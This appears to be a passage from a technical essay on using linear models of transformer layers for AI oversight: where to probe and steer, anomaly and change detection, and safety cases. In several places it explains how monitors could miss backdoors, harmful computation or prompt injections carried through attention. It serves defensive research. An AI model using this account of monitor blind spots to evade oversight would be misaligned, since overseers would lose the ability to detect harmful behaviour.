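The behaviour may also be missing from the data. A sample of 1,000 prompts, about the size that Fernando and Guitchounts used, has a 1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require about 300,000 prompts. Exact Jacobians don't solve this, because a gate that opens only for the trigger can have a derivative close to zero on every ordinary prompt. Auditors who already have examples of the behaviour could give them extra weight in the fit, but they could also train a probe on them. Reward hacking was easier for Goodfire to sample because it appeared in at least half of the runs.

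### Placement

The best layer for reading a property may differ from the best layer for changing it. A probe can read a property wherever the activations contain it, even if later layers ignore it, but an intervention works only if changing the activation changes the output. In the four-coordinate stream described earlier, for example, a probe could read the third coordinate perfectly, even though changing it would have no effect.

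The observability Gramian measures how strongly any direction at any layer affects the model's output. A monitor meant to stop an action must also read the state early enough to leave time to respond. A sensible choice would be the earliest layer where a probe reads the property reliably and the Gramian shows that the probe's direction still affects the output.

In GPT-2-large, the best layer for an injection depended on the task, so Nettasinghe and Joseph argue against always steering at the last layer. Similarly, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that an individual feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

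Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change a rhyme in a couplet by Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, their description of the activation suggested that the model was going to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference as a steering vector. This worked only about half the time. One explanation they suggest is that the plan has its main effect at a different layer from the one they chose. Comparing the gains of the same concept across layers could test that explanation, provided the injections were as large as theirs.

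Feedback can make the choice of layer less critical. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show that popular steering methods behave like proportional controllers, whose correction is a multiple of the current error. The paper's method adds a term that accumulates errors across layers and another that counteracts rapid changes, making it a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a type common in industry. Because this controller can correct its mistakes at later layers, it needs a less accurate model of how activations change across layers than a schedule fixed in advance does. It still can't succeed by steering along directions that have no effect on the output.

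Placement may not require a depth model, mainly because trying every layer takes little compute. A 36-layer network needs only 36 probes, and one backward pass gives the first-order effect of an injection at each layer. Monitors can also combine layers instead of choosing among them. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) does this with nonlinear predictors of concepts. Its method finds important directions from the average outer product of the predictors' gradients, the same kind of matrix that gave the right order for the product unit in the previous section. The resulting monitors detected hallucinated and toxic content more accurately than language models that judged the text directly. A depth model would be more useful where labelled examples are scarce or where the overseer needs to know the effects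 on many outputs at once.

### Anomaly detection

Engineers often run a model alongside a machine and compare its predictions with the sensor readings. If the pressure after a pump falls steadily below the prediction, the pipe may be leaking. The corresponding quantity for a transformer layer is the residual

e(ℓ) = x(ℓ+1) − A(ℓ)x(ℓ) − B(ℓ)u(ℓ),

where u(ℓ) is the attention write. (This residual is a prediction error and has nothing to do with the residual stream.) The length of e(ℓ) is a poor alarm signal because some directions are always hard to predict. A common alternative is the score e(ℓ)ᵀS⁻¹e(ℓ), where S is the covariance of the errors on normal text. It gives more weight to errors in directions that the model usually predicts well.

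The fits in this literature would provide a noisy baseline, since Dhor and Chen's separate layer fits had relative errors of 24 to 33%. If the normal error is 25% of the vector's length, a 10% disturbance in an unrelated direction raises the total to only √(0.25² + 0.10²), or about 27%. The weighted score could still detect the disturbance if the normal error in that direction were small. If it were typically 0.5%, a 10% disturbance would be 20 times the usual error.

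The number of checks also makes false alarms likely. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a 36-layer model involves 36,000 residuals. Even if only one normal residual in 10,000 exceeded the threshold, the monitor would raise an average of 3.6 false alarms per answer. It would need a much stricter threshold or a way to combine evidence across tokens, and either could cause it to miss a brief anomaly.

The comparison with a leaking pipe also has a basic flaw. A leak changes the physical system, so the old model no longer describes it, but a transformer uses the same weights for an honest answer and a deceptive one. A large residual therefore shows that the linear approximation is poor for that input, which might happen with an obscure language or unusual formatting. A harmful computation could use directions that the linear model predicts well and leave hardly any residual.

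A monitor that treats attention writes as known inputs can also miss attacks that arrive through them. Suppose a web page contains a malicious instruction, and attention carries it to the token where the model chooses its next action. The instruction enters the equation through u(ℓ), so e(ℓ) stays small if the layer responds to that input normally. The monitor would also need to check whether the writes are unusual.

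None of the depth models described so far has been tested as an anomaly detector. A useful test would compare a depth model with a simpler score, such as an activation's distance from the average for normal text, on the same harmful and harmless examples. To detect tampering with activations, an auditor can recompute the layer exactly instead of using a surrogate, and any difference beyond rounding is evidence of interference.

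### Change detection

Developers often train a released model further, and an overseer may want to know whether the update changed more than the developers intended. The overseer could fit a depth model before and after the update, using the same text, and measure how much the two fits differ.

This comparison should be easier than the seed test described earlier, which failed partly because each network had its own list of functions. An updated network starts from the old one's weights, so the same functions and coordinates can be used for both. The lists still won't be exactly closed, so some of the difference between the networks may come from the approximation.

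The distances in that experiment did help distinguish model families. When Dhor and Chen used the largest difference between matched eigenvalues, a randomly chosen pair of seed copies was closer than a randomly chosen pair from different model families 75% of the time. A measure that uses all the eigenvalues raised this to 84%, and to 97% at middle depth. But telling model families apart is much easier than noticing a small update, and none of these comparisons involved a model before and after further training.

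Comparing eigenvalues alone could also miss a change. Dhor and Chen state that two models with the same eigenvalues are "indistinguishable under first-order interventions", but their proof concerns the algebra of projections onto the modes, which leaves out the effects of B and C. For example, two systems with A = diag(1, 0.5) and B = (1, 1) have the same eigenvalues, but the first system's output could be the first coordinate and the second system's output the second. After three layers, a unit injection would change the first output by 1 and the second by only 0.125. Comparing the responses of chosen outputs, which the Hankel matrices record, would be safer for oversight.

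The developer could also compare the weights directly. That would reveal every numerical change but not its effect. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP, and permuting the surrounding matrices to match, changes many weights but leaves the function the same. A fitted model would correctly show no difference. It would also show almost no difference if training had added a backdoor that affects one prompt in 100,000, for the reason given above.

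To decide which differences matter, the overseer needs to know how much a harmless update changes the fit. This would require several ordinary fine-tuning runs, which would give a range to compare against in addition to the sampling floor. An update within that range could still contain a rare backdoor, so the method is better suited to finding broad changes than to ruling out small ones.

### Safety cases

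A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One kind attributes a behaviour to an internal mechanism and defends that attribution. Dhor and Chen say their identifiability theorem supplies a missing piece of this argument, a certificate that the mechanism is a property of the model and not of the procedure that found it.

They also say that the certificate does not address whether the analysis covers all relevant behaviour, whether the result holds on other kinds of input, or whether it withstands an adversary. It does not give a decomposition that people can read either. In their view, a safety case that needs both an identifiable property and a readable explanation will need two tools and should state where it uses each.

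Even within those limits, "mechanism" is too strong a word for what the theorem proves. The theorem concerns the complete list of eigenvalues, whereas a mechanism would more plausibly correspond to a few selected modes. In the experiment described earlier, the selected modes changed considerably with the sample of text. Dhor and Chen acknowledge that identifying the complete list does not identify a selection from it.

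The eigenvalues could support, at most, the claim that two teams using the same functions, kind of text and treatment of attention writes should get similar values. A coverage bound would be more directly relevant to safety. For example, a developer might claim that no change of length 20 or less in the directions a monitor ignores can move a refusal score by more than 0.2. Evaluators could test that claim by searching for a counterexample.
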